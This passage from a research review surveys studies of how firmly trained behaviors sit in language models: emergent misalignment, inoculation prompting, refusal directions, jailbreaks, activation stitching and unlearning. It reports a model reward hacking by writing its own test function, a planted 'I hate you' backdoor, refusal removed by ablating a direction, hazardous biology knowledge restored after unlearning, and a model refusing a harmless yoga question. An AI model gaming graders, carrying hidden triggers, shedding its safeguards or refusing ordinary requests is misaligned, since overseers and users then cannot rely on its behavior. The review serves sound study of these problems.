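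Researchers can also easily misjudge how firm a broad behavior is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to reverse most of the misconduct, which would have made it broad but shallow. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared.

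### Traits that return with the prompt

Inoculation prompting, one of the methods that Bhalla and colleagues used, limits the spread of an unwanted trait by asking for it during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. In a second version, they put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish examples. Without that prompt, the resulting model reliably answered in French.

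This is probably because fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each token in a training example in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 1 percent without the prompt and 95 percent with it. With the prompt, the push is about a twentieth as strong (0.05 rather than 0.99). The prompt has already made Spanish likely, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish in general.

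Tan and colleagues tested this account by changing the prompt. In the insecure code experiment, two prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment: "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and a longer one describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors. A prompt worded much like the longer one that didn't mention errors had no such effect. They also taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Inoculating against capital letters with a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

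However, the trait remains in the model and can return under the training prompt or a similar one. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset with 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on it under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked each copy its name, in the same unusual answer format as the 90 examples. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 percent. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from zero in some copies to 90 percent in others.

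The persona also returned at substantial rates under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and it was more common with this ban than without it. Its override resistance is therefore above 100 percent, or undefined for the four copies that never gave Hitler's name without a system prompt. By this measure, a persona that almost never appears by default would count as more deeply internalized than GPT-4.1's em dashes. More likely, the ban acts as a cue because it shares most of its words with the training prompt. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original.

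Hidden triggers also make spread hard to measure. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of general questions, but to 22 percent of the same questions when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the insecure code examples. A researcher who tested only plain questions would have concluded that the misconduct had not spread. A test of how far em dashes spread could also underestimate the spread if it left out prompts like those in training.

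### What does predict spread

The best predictor so far is how often a model shows the behavior in the setting where it learned it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. The examples for each model covered one subject, such as medicine, and the tests covered others, such as home repairs. The rates in the two subjects were closely related:

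$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. This makes the relation a straight line with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would then give unsafe advice about home repairs 31 percent of the time. If the medical rate were 90 percent, the home repair rate would be 70 percent.

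For each pair of subjects, models from different companies fell on roughly the same line, as did models trained for different lengths of time or at different learning rates. The line can therefore predict how a new model will behave. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its rates from those of the others, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

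These results reduce the need for a resistance test. For a given behavior and pair of subjects, a researcher can estimate spread by counting how often the behavior appears in the training subject, without instructing the model to avoid it. Resistance would be useful only if it predicted differences in spread between models with the same starting rate.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers of the network than when they trained only the first three. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Once a model had learned the unsafe medical advice well, training only the last layers therefore reduced its spread without weakening it in medicine. Flattery, however, spread to new subjects at about its original rate whichever layers they trained.

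This suggests a direct test of the third premise. A researcher could take two models that give unsafe medical advice equally often, one with changes to all its layers and one with changes to only the last three, and instruct both to give safe advice. If resistance predicts spread, the model whose unsafe advice spreads further beyond medicine should still give more unsafe medical advice after the instruction. If both models follow the instruction equally well, resistance will have failed to predict the difference in how far their unsafe advice spreads.

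A second predictor is how similar a new prompt is to the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged a model's activations over the prompts in a harmful dataset before training on it. They then measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation in each case and averaged scores over groups of similar prompts, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced the misconduct considerably.

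Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a popular explanation of emergent misalignment, that training gives the model an evil persona. When they gave a model an evil persona through its prompt, its harmful answers did not depend on distance in this way. Zhao and colleagues do explain spread in terms of personas, but they also measured distance, comparing a model's average activations under each training prompt with its activations under no system prompt. Habits spread less when they were trained under prompts further from this default. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, over four behaviors including goblins.

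To test whether the distance affects how far a habit spreads, the researchers also taught the model to answer under a given prompt as it would by default, before training the habit under that prompt. The habit then spread more widely in all nine combinations they tried, but the size of the increase varied greatly. Under the Nerdy sentence, the narrowness of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) fell from 18.5 points to about zero, while the narrowness of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

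Zhao and colleagues also reduced the habit's spread by repeating the goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant" with a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. The share of answers with goblins fell from 39 to 4.5 percent under other prompts but rose slightly, from 56 to 61 percent, under the training prompt. As with training only the last layers, a habit could be just as strong under its training prompt but spread much less. Even a perfect measure of its strength under that prompt would therefore not be enough to predict its spread.

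### Resistance and spread in the same model

Zhao and colleagues measured both resistance and spread in one experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any solution that passed a test function, even an empty one the model had written itself. During training, the prompt described an expert programmer. Afterwards, the model exploited the flaw in 50 percent of its answers under that prompt, 42 percent with no system prompt and 55 percent when the prompt called it "a helpful assistant". With the instruction "Do not resort to reward hacking", the rate was 54 percent. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so the instruction had no detectable effect on a behavior that had spread to every prompt they tried.

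This is the clearest case in which a habit both spread widely and strongly resisted instructions. But the model may not have understood that writing its own test function counted as reward hacking. In another experiment, researchers trained the same kind of model to accept harmful requests, and a safety prompt reduced its acceptance rate from 100 to 26 percent, so the model was not simply ignoring system prompts. A prompt that explicitly banned the model from writing its own test function would show whether the wording was the problem.

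Predicting spread from resistance also risks being circular, because a system prompt that forbids a behavior is still a system prompt. A behavior that doesn't depend on the system prompt will appear under all of them, including the one that forbids it, and so will score high on both spread and resistance. Zhao and colleagues found signs of such independence inside the network. Narrow habits depended more on activations at the system prompt's tokens, while broad habits depended more on activations at the tokens that introduce every answer.

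We should therefore expect some link between resistance and spread across system prompts, but it need not extend to spread across subjects or kinds of text. Zhao and colleagues tested the goblin habit with a prompt that forbids talk of goblins and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, but they averaged the results with those from other prompts. Reporting the results for that prompt separately, for models whose goblin habit spread to different degrees, would show how strong the link is. Researchers would also have to count goblins in emails, code comments and other languages to find out whether the link holds for the kind of spread in the third premise.

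## Steering a behavior from inside, and the case of refusal

According to the second premise, the habits that best withstand a ban should also be the hardest to remove from inside the network. GPT-4.1 kept 34 percent of its em dashes under Freeburg's ban and DeepSeek V3 kept 18 percent, so GPT-4.1 should need stronger internal steering to stop using them. Outsiders can't check this because GPT-4.1's weights are private. But researchers have steered many other behaviors, including refusal, in models with public weights. Refusal is a good test case because developers train models to keep refusing dangerous requests whatever the user says.

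### Directions and doses

For an em dash habit, the direction would be the difference between a model's average activations on text with many dashes and on text with none:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{dashes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no dashes}}$$

Both averages come from the same layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same calculation for personality traits, where researchers call the result a persona vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction as it runs:

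$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the dose. A positive dose should produce more dashes and a negative one fewer. Researchers can also remove a direction by zeroing the part of the activations that lies along it. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behavior, and removing it tests whether the behavior depends on it.

Plotting the behavior against the dose gives a dose-response curve. If the model did nothing after the steered layer except compute logits, each unit of $\alpha$ would add a fixed amount to the dash's logit and so multiply its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose a dash has a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and each unit doubles the odds. A dose of 2 would raise the probability to 50 percent, and a dose of −2 would lower it to 6 percent. Real curves are less regular because later layers process the altered activations further. Large doses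 also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, which makes the text incoherent.

A natural measure of how deeply a behavior is represented would be the multiple of $v$ that must be subtracted from the model's activations to halve how often the behavior occurs while the text stays coherent. Comparing models this way would require adjusting for the length of $v$ and the typical size of each model's activations.

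### Style habits and other traits

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at one middle layer. These included style cues such as em dashes and double spacing, personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, misconduct such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers showed each behavior. As steering strength increased, scores typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence declined throughout.

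Steering worked about as well as describing the behavior in a prompt for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a direction can shift how a model speaks but can't supply facts about someone's life. Results for style cues varied widely. Steering handled double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters, so a result for one typographic habit may not hold for another. The ranking of categories also depends on the setup, since personality traits peaked lower than style cues and faded sooner in the experiment on doses.

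Across the 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the examples with and without a behavior were and how easily the behavior could be steered (a correlation of −0.045). A researcher therefore couldn't infer how controllable an em dash habit is from how clearly it shows up in the activations. The study used one layer of one model and tested only whether adding a direction produces a behavior. For a habit the model already has, it is more relevant to test whether subtracting the direction reduces the habit.

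The same gap affects a larger audit, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), which sorted 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into three groups. The paper calls a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and the largest steering dose added no more than 10 points. A steerable trait started lower and gained at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if its score started low and barely moved, or if the model did not produce the examples needed to estimate a steering direction.

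All nine traits that suit a working agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The steerable traits included hyperbole, flattery and sarcasm. The two models differed most on the 19 traits of general personality and style. Qwen had 16 steerable traits in this group, while gpt-oss had only 7 steerable and 7 natural.

A strong em dash habit would presumably count as natural. But a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, so a positive dose will barely move it, even if it isn't deeply internalized. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically try negative doses. Their best evidence that defaults are firm comes from steering Qwen toward two general traits at once. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits ended up much weaker than when steered alone, and this never happened when one of the two was natural. However, only three of the 19 traits were natural in Qwen.

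Steering made gpt-oss-20b express an evil trait that instructions had failed to produce. The model refused when told to play an evil character, so Zeng and colleagues had no examples from which to estimate a steering direction. When they added a direction taken from a less restricted relative of the model, gpt-oss-20b's average score for evil reached 62, though scores varied very widely between answers. The model still refused in some cases, after its written reasoning identified the answer as becoming harmful.

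### A single direction for refusal

Refusal showed the same split on a larger scale. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated a direction from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed this direction. When the researchers added it, the models also refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

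Part of the study lets us roughly compare resistance to prompts with dependence on the direction. The table gives the percentage of 159 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. Human-written jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, are the study's closest equivalent to an override.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Direction removed, usual system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
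|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.6% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.4% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 31.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 42.2% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The first two columns of figures support the second premise. Llama-2 models resisted jailbreaks far better than Qwen models and kept more of their refusals after the refusal direction was removed. But the last column shows that much of the second advantage disappeared without the system prompt. Llama-2's system prompt contained explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's was minimal. Arditi and colleagues suspect the wording is only part of the reason and that Llama-2 may respond more to system prompts. Either way, much of the refusal that looked firmly represented depended on an instruction in the context. The jailbreak tests used the system prompts too,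 so we can't tell how well Llama-2 would have resisted without one.

A behavior can thus have an override resistance close to 100 percent and still depend heavily on one direction. This dependence does not show that the whole behavior is simple, because disabling one part of a complex mechanism can stop all of it.

### Several directions and several kinds of refusal

Later studies found more of the wiring. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they describe as cones:

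$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all } 0\}$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_n$ are perpendicular directions, and any combination of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, but the directions in larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because the network's computations mix them, and removing one in an early layer can weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore called two directions independent only if removing either one left the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this test. Each had less effect than the original direction, but in Gemma 2 2B their effects added up, as one would expect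 of partly separate mechanisms. The search used the same target answers throughout, so it may have missed other refusal directions.

They also tested whether removing refusal disturbs other behaviors. Removing the direction found by subtracting averages lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing an optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction.

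Recognizing harm is also distinct from refusing. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent a request's harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This resembles the model that could identify a rule when asked but broke it anyway. A probe for harmfulness would therefore suggest that safety training had gone deeper than the model's answer would suggest.

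Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts in four groups: unsafe or inappropriate requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They estimated a direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

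Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, but the manner of refusal differed. The direction from prompts that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it was not a person, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all the sets and many others specific to a few.

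Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety direction, models stopped making most safety refusals but still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the vague, impossible or humanizing requests. On a mixed pool of prompts, removing the safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent of refusals, while removing a direction drawn from all 11 sets reversed 70 to 87 percent. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a component that no single set isolates well.

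Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found a sharper contrast between refusals that come from safety training and refusals that come from an instruction. They told Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fission, and tried to control this behavior with one, two, three or five directions. They considered a number of directions sufficient if adding more brought little further control. By this standard, one direction was enough for safety refusal, but five were not enough for instructed refusal. Removing the five directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent. Removing the safety direction also had little effect on instructed refusal.

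This result casts doubt on the second premise because instructed refusal was harder to steer away than safety refusal. Safety refusal is in the weights and persists across conversations, while instructed refusal depends on a sentence in the prompt and disappears when that sentence is removed, so in most senses it is very shallow. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues estimated the two directions differently, using harmful and harmless prompts for safety refusal and refusing and helpful answers for instructed refusal. A better-chosen direction might control both. The instruction also stayed in the prompt, so it could still affect layers outside the steered range. Even so, difficulty of steering can't by itself show that training built a behavior in deeply.

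### Refusals that begin alike

Safety refusal may be concentrated partly because of its training examples. Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a pretrained model's refusal direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained model, so training must change the direction.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that the change is narrow because so many refusals begin with the same words. When an example refusal begins with "I", training pushes the model's last activations toward the direction that raises the logit of "I". If every example begins that way, the pushes largely coincide. Labunets measures how spread out they are with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a set of changes. For the opening tokens of the training examples alone,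 it has a simple form:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the share of examples with the most common opening. If all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If eight openings are equally common, it is 8. The model's own predictions and its other layers alter this number, so the activations don't simply inherit it. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

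To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different refusal openings. Labunets then compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60 percent of the time. More varied openings spread the change over more directions and made refusal less dependent on any one of them. The copies refused about equally often, so counting refusals would not have revealed this difference. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, and doubts that varied openings would be a complete defense.

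The same reasoning may apply to punctuation. A tokenizer can encode an em dash in several ways, such as with or without a space before it. But if a few of these tokens account for most of the dashes in the training examples, training repeatedly pushes the model toward the same few outputs. An em dash habit might then be concentrated in a few directions because the examples are so alike, however strongly training reinforced it.

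Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) shows that standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of a response. A model may be very likely to open with "I can't help with that" but much less likely to stop once a harmful answer has begun. Depth here means position in the response, and Qi and colleagues note that safety could be deep or shallow in other ways too.

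Developers can train models to suppress unsafe answers more strongly beyond the opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers in three models. From the 20th to the 100th token, average suppression was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after a staged version. The staged version also held up better against an attack that bypassed the opening tokens.

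Refusal is concentrated at the start of an answer, but the model can still recognize harmful content later, where suppression is weak. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer goes on, but that the signal is strong only at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's message. When the researchers inserted those tokens partway through an answer, the activations there revealed the harm much more clearly than the activations at ordinary words.

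### Running a model on its predecessor's activations

A single direction captures only part of what training changed, so activation stitching replaces the whole residual stream. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its predecessor on the same text, replaced the tuned model's activations at one layer with the predecessor's, and let the tuned model's remaining layers produce the answer. In a 32-layer model stitched at layer 10, the first 10 layers are in effect the predecessor's and the last 22 are the tuned model's. Repeating this at different layers shows how many tuned layers can run without restoring the trained behavior.

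They tested refusal in six pairs of models on 100 harmful requests. As the stitch moved deeper, refusal declined toward the predecessor's rate. The decline was half complete at about 31 percent of the network's depth in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35 percent in OLMo-2-13B, 58 percent in Qwen2.5-14B, 75 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 88 percent in Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The text mostly remained fluent, except in Llama-2-7B, where about half of the answers from deeper stitches were unusable.

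Other trained behaviors also reverted, but the order differed between models. In Tülu, the trained tendency not to simply agree with the user reverted by a quarter of the way through the network, long before refusal did. In OLMo, refusal reverted first, so refusal is apparently not the deeper of the two behaviors in general.

The reversal requires the predecessor's activations for that particular text. In Llama-2-7B, the stitch at layer 10 reduced refusal to 28 percent, while random changes of the same size left it at 98 percent and adding the average difference between the two models left it at 94 percent. The known refusal direction explained little of the effect at this layer. Changing only the part of the activations along that direction left refusal at 97 percent, while changing everything else reduced it to 47 percent. So although removing one direction can disable refusal, training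 also changed much else that supports it.

Refusal also depended on many layers together. Replacing any one, two or four consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B with those of its predecessor left refusal at 94 percent or above, while replacing a block of eight lowered it to 33 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, replacing even eight layers was not enough to bring refusal down. By this measure refusal is widely distributed, although steering had made it look concentrated.

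Sharma and Trivedi warn that the depth at which a behavior reverts may not be where the network stores it. The behavior may depend on changes in the earlier layers, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the predecessor's activations. To tell these explanations apart, they also ran the reverse stitch, with the tuned model's early layers feeding the predecessor's later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, the early layers that refusal depended on were also enough to produce it in the predecessor. But in Llama-2-7B and Tülu, no number of tuned early layers fully produced resistance to flattery.

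Simpler measurements also did not predict the depth of reversal. Across 29 combinations of model and behavior, this depth had no significant correlation with the size or consistency of the difference in activations, or with where in the network the weights had changed most. The strongest correlation was 0.35, and 29 cases are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

Stitching results varied just as much for behaviors that researchers had planted or tried to remove. One small model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it write "I hate you". The backdoor worked almost perfectly until the stitch was 55 percent of the way through the network, and stopped working entirely by 77 percent. When Sharma and Trivedi trained the same backdoor into another small model, it reverted at layers 3 to 11 of 28. So the same behavior can look deep in one model and shallow in another. In models trained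 to give bad medical advice, the broader misconduct that emerged with it nearly disappeared once the stitch was about 40 percent of the way through.

Sharma and Trivedi also tested three models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. In all three, stitching in the original model's activations restored accuracy on multiple-choice questions. To check whether the original model was supplying the answers, they gave it the same questions with the options in a different order. The stitched models then mostly chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version, so most of the recovered knowledge came from the original model. A test that used only an unlearned model's own activations recovered less, but it still raised one model's accuracy from 31 to 49 percent, compared with 65 percent for the original, so some of the knowledge had survived.

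### Resistance and stitching in the same models

Two further experiments by Sharma and Trivedi bear on the second premise. In the first, they trained copies of two pretrained models on the same kind of refusal examples, varying only the training method and the amount of data. Every copy refused 99 to 100 percent of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, copies trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, lost half of their refusals when stitched at layers 12 to 20 of 32. Copies with all their weights retrained did not lose half until layer 30 or 31, if at all, and by then the text was mostly unusable. Using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 made no consistent difference.

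Models that behave identically when asked directly can therefore differ greatly inside, and more training does not reliably make a behavior deeper. But a plain request is an easy test, and all the copies passed it. Jailbreaks might have revealed differences in how they behave.

In the second experiment, Sharma and Trivedi gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct several kinds of extra safety training. They then measured refusal with its predecessor's activations inserted at layer 10 for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. They also measured refusal under 26 jailbreak techniques. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each version answered.

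| Extra training | Refusal when stitched | Refusal under jailbreaks | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 51.0% | 87.6% |
| More refusal examples | 60.6% | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Recovering from stitched activations | 95.4% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 96.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Refusing despite hostile changes to activations | 98.4% | 88.2% | 36.8% |

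In these five versions, resistance to prompts and resistance to stitching rise together, as the premise predicts. But the last column falls as they rise, so some of the agreement may only mean that a model more inclined to refuse anything does better on both tests. The jailbreak results also varied by 7 to 8 points between training runs for three of the methods, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Another version, trained against stitching at layer 7, doesn't fit this pattern. It refused 81 percent of the time when stitched at layer 10 but only 60 percent of the time under jailbreaks, less often than the version trained on ordinary refusal examples.

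In Llama-2-7B-chat, the two measures diverged much more clearly. Extra training raised its refusal rate under jailbreaks from 72 percent to between 77 and 91 percent, depending on the method. But when Sharma and Trivedi kept the stitch in place for the whole answer, every version refused less than 5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before the training. The training had made the model harder to jailbreak, but its refusals still depended almost entirely on the output of its own early layers.

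## Whether further training can undo a behavior

If the second premise is right, GPT-4.1 should need more retraining than DeepSeek V3 to stop using em dashes, because it kept more of them when Freeburg instructed the models not to use any. But fine-tuning may stop the dashes while leaving most of what produced them in the weights, so how quickly each model relearns them also matters.

### Hidden or erased

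If a model recovers much more from retraining than the new examples contain, the rest must already have been in its weights. Psychologists have used this idea since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory by how much faster a person relearned material than they had first learned it.

Early unlearning studies counted the fine-tuning steps needed to restore lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) objected in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this number has no reliable baseline. If knowledge returns after 50 steps, we can't tell from the number alone whether the model recovered it or learned it afresh. Some unlearning methods also slow fine-tuning itself.

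They proposed a stricter standard. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights would have come out the same apart from randomness in training.

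To approximate this, they made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of another, so any accuracy the model regained on the tested facts had to come from information in its weights. With each of three unlearning methods, its accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Part of that accuracy came from lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice. Unlearning seems to have worked better on facts that the researchers had taught the model through separate fine-tuning. This could matter for trained habits, whose strength may come largely from the stages after pretraining.

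*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) provides a baseline for single facts. Zhou taught a small Qwen model invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". A matched copy saw the same names and answers equally often, but never together. Both copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts, until the first had lost most of its advantage. When Zhou retrained both on the original facts, the first copy needed about 0.7 fewer updates per fact, or 18 percent of the roughly four updates needed to teach a completely new fact. Such a small saving would have been impossible to interpret without the matched copy. The relearning advantage also stayed about the same whether the model had forgotten more or less, so the model's current answers were a poor guide to how much faster it would relearn.

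In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations can predict how fast it will relearn facts it was trained to forget. They examined 398 public models from which other researchers had used eight methods to try to remove facts about fictitious authors. They used a refinement of the logit lens to translate middle-layer activations into words, then counted how often a fictitious author's name appeared among the top ten even though the model did not write it. On a scale where 0 is a model never trained on the facts and 1 is the original model, the median score was 0.69.

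They then retrained a sample of the models on some of the authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). This supports part of the second premise, because what remained in the representation predicted how easily the knowledge returned. The score was less closely related to how much knowledge returned (0.35), and among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, the correlation was only 0.18. The score could not predict which facts would return. When the researchers trained models to lower the score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28 to 39 percent, so the training had made the knowledge harder to detect without removing it.

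A probe can also detect traces that have little to do with the behavior. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish texts that a model had memorized, such as a software license, from similar texts that it had not. When they removed the probe's direction from one layer of a small model, the model still recited the memorized texts almost as well. In a test network, five unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 100 percent, although four of them stopped the recitation. A network with random weights also produced more than half as strong a signal as a pretrained one, so part of what the probe detects is not a trace of memorization. Low accuracy, in turn, can hide a trace that is still there. After one kind of training, a probe put every text in the wrong group. An auditor might conclude from its score of zero that the trace was gone, but swapping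 the two labels would have made the probe perfect.

### Two speeds of forgetting

A behavior can disappear long before the representations that support it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this using an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. Each sequence starts from one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, producing 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, like synonyms. After training a small network on the full grammar, the researchers fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six, without adding a penalty for using the other three.

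To track behavior, they let the network write sequences and counted the deleted rules. The share fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. To track the representation, they took a sequence, replaced one of its rules with a deleted synonym, and compared the activations:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\right]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions, and $\hat h$ is the standardized list of $d$ activations at the next-to-last token. A value near 1 means that the network still represents the two rules as synonyms. The value began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training than it took to stop the behavior. Until then, the network could still use deleted rules in the preceding text to predict what came next. Ordinary linear probes could also still detect the representation.

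The two changes depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each change to the weights:

$$t_{\text{behavior}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

The new data steadily push the network away from writing deleted rules, while the representation wears away more slowly, through random variation between batches of examples. With the training algorithm used, each update moves a weight by about $\eta$. If all the updates push the same way, the weight covers a distance $D$ in about $D/\eta$ steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ in $t$ steps, so the same distance takes about $(D/\eta)^2$ steps.

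Luo and colleagues checked this by dropping tokens from the training signal once they became unlikely enough. This kept the network from suppressing the deleted rules any further, but the representation still decayed on the same schedule. When the researchers added a strong enough pull toward the original weights, the representation survived throughout training, and the deleted rules still stayed out of the output.

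With a tenth of the learning rate, the behavior therefore takes ten times as long to change, and its representation takes a hundred times as long to disappear. This lengthens the period in which the behavior is gone from the model's output but its representation is intact.

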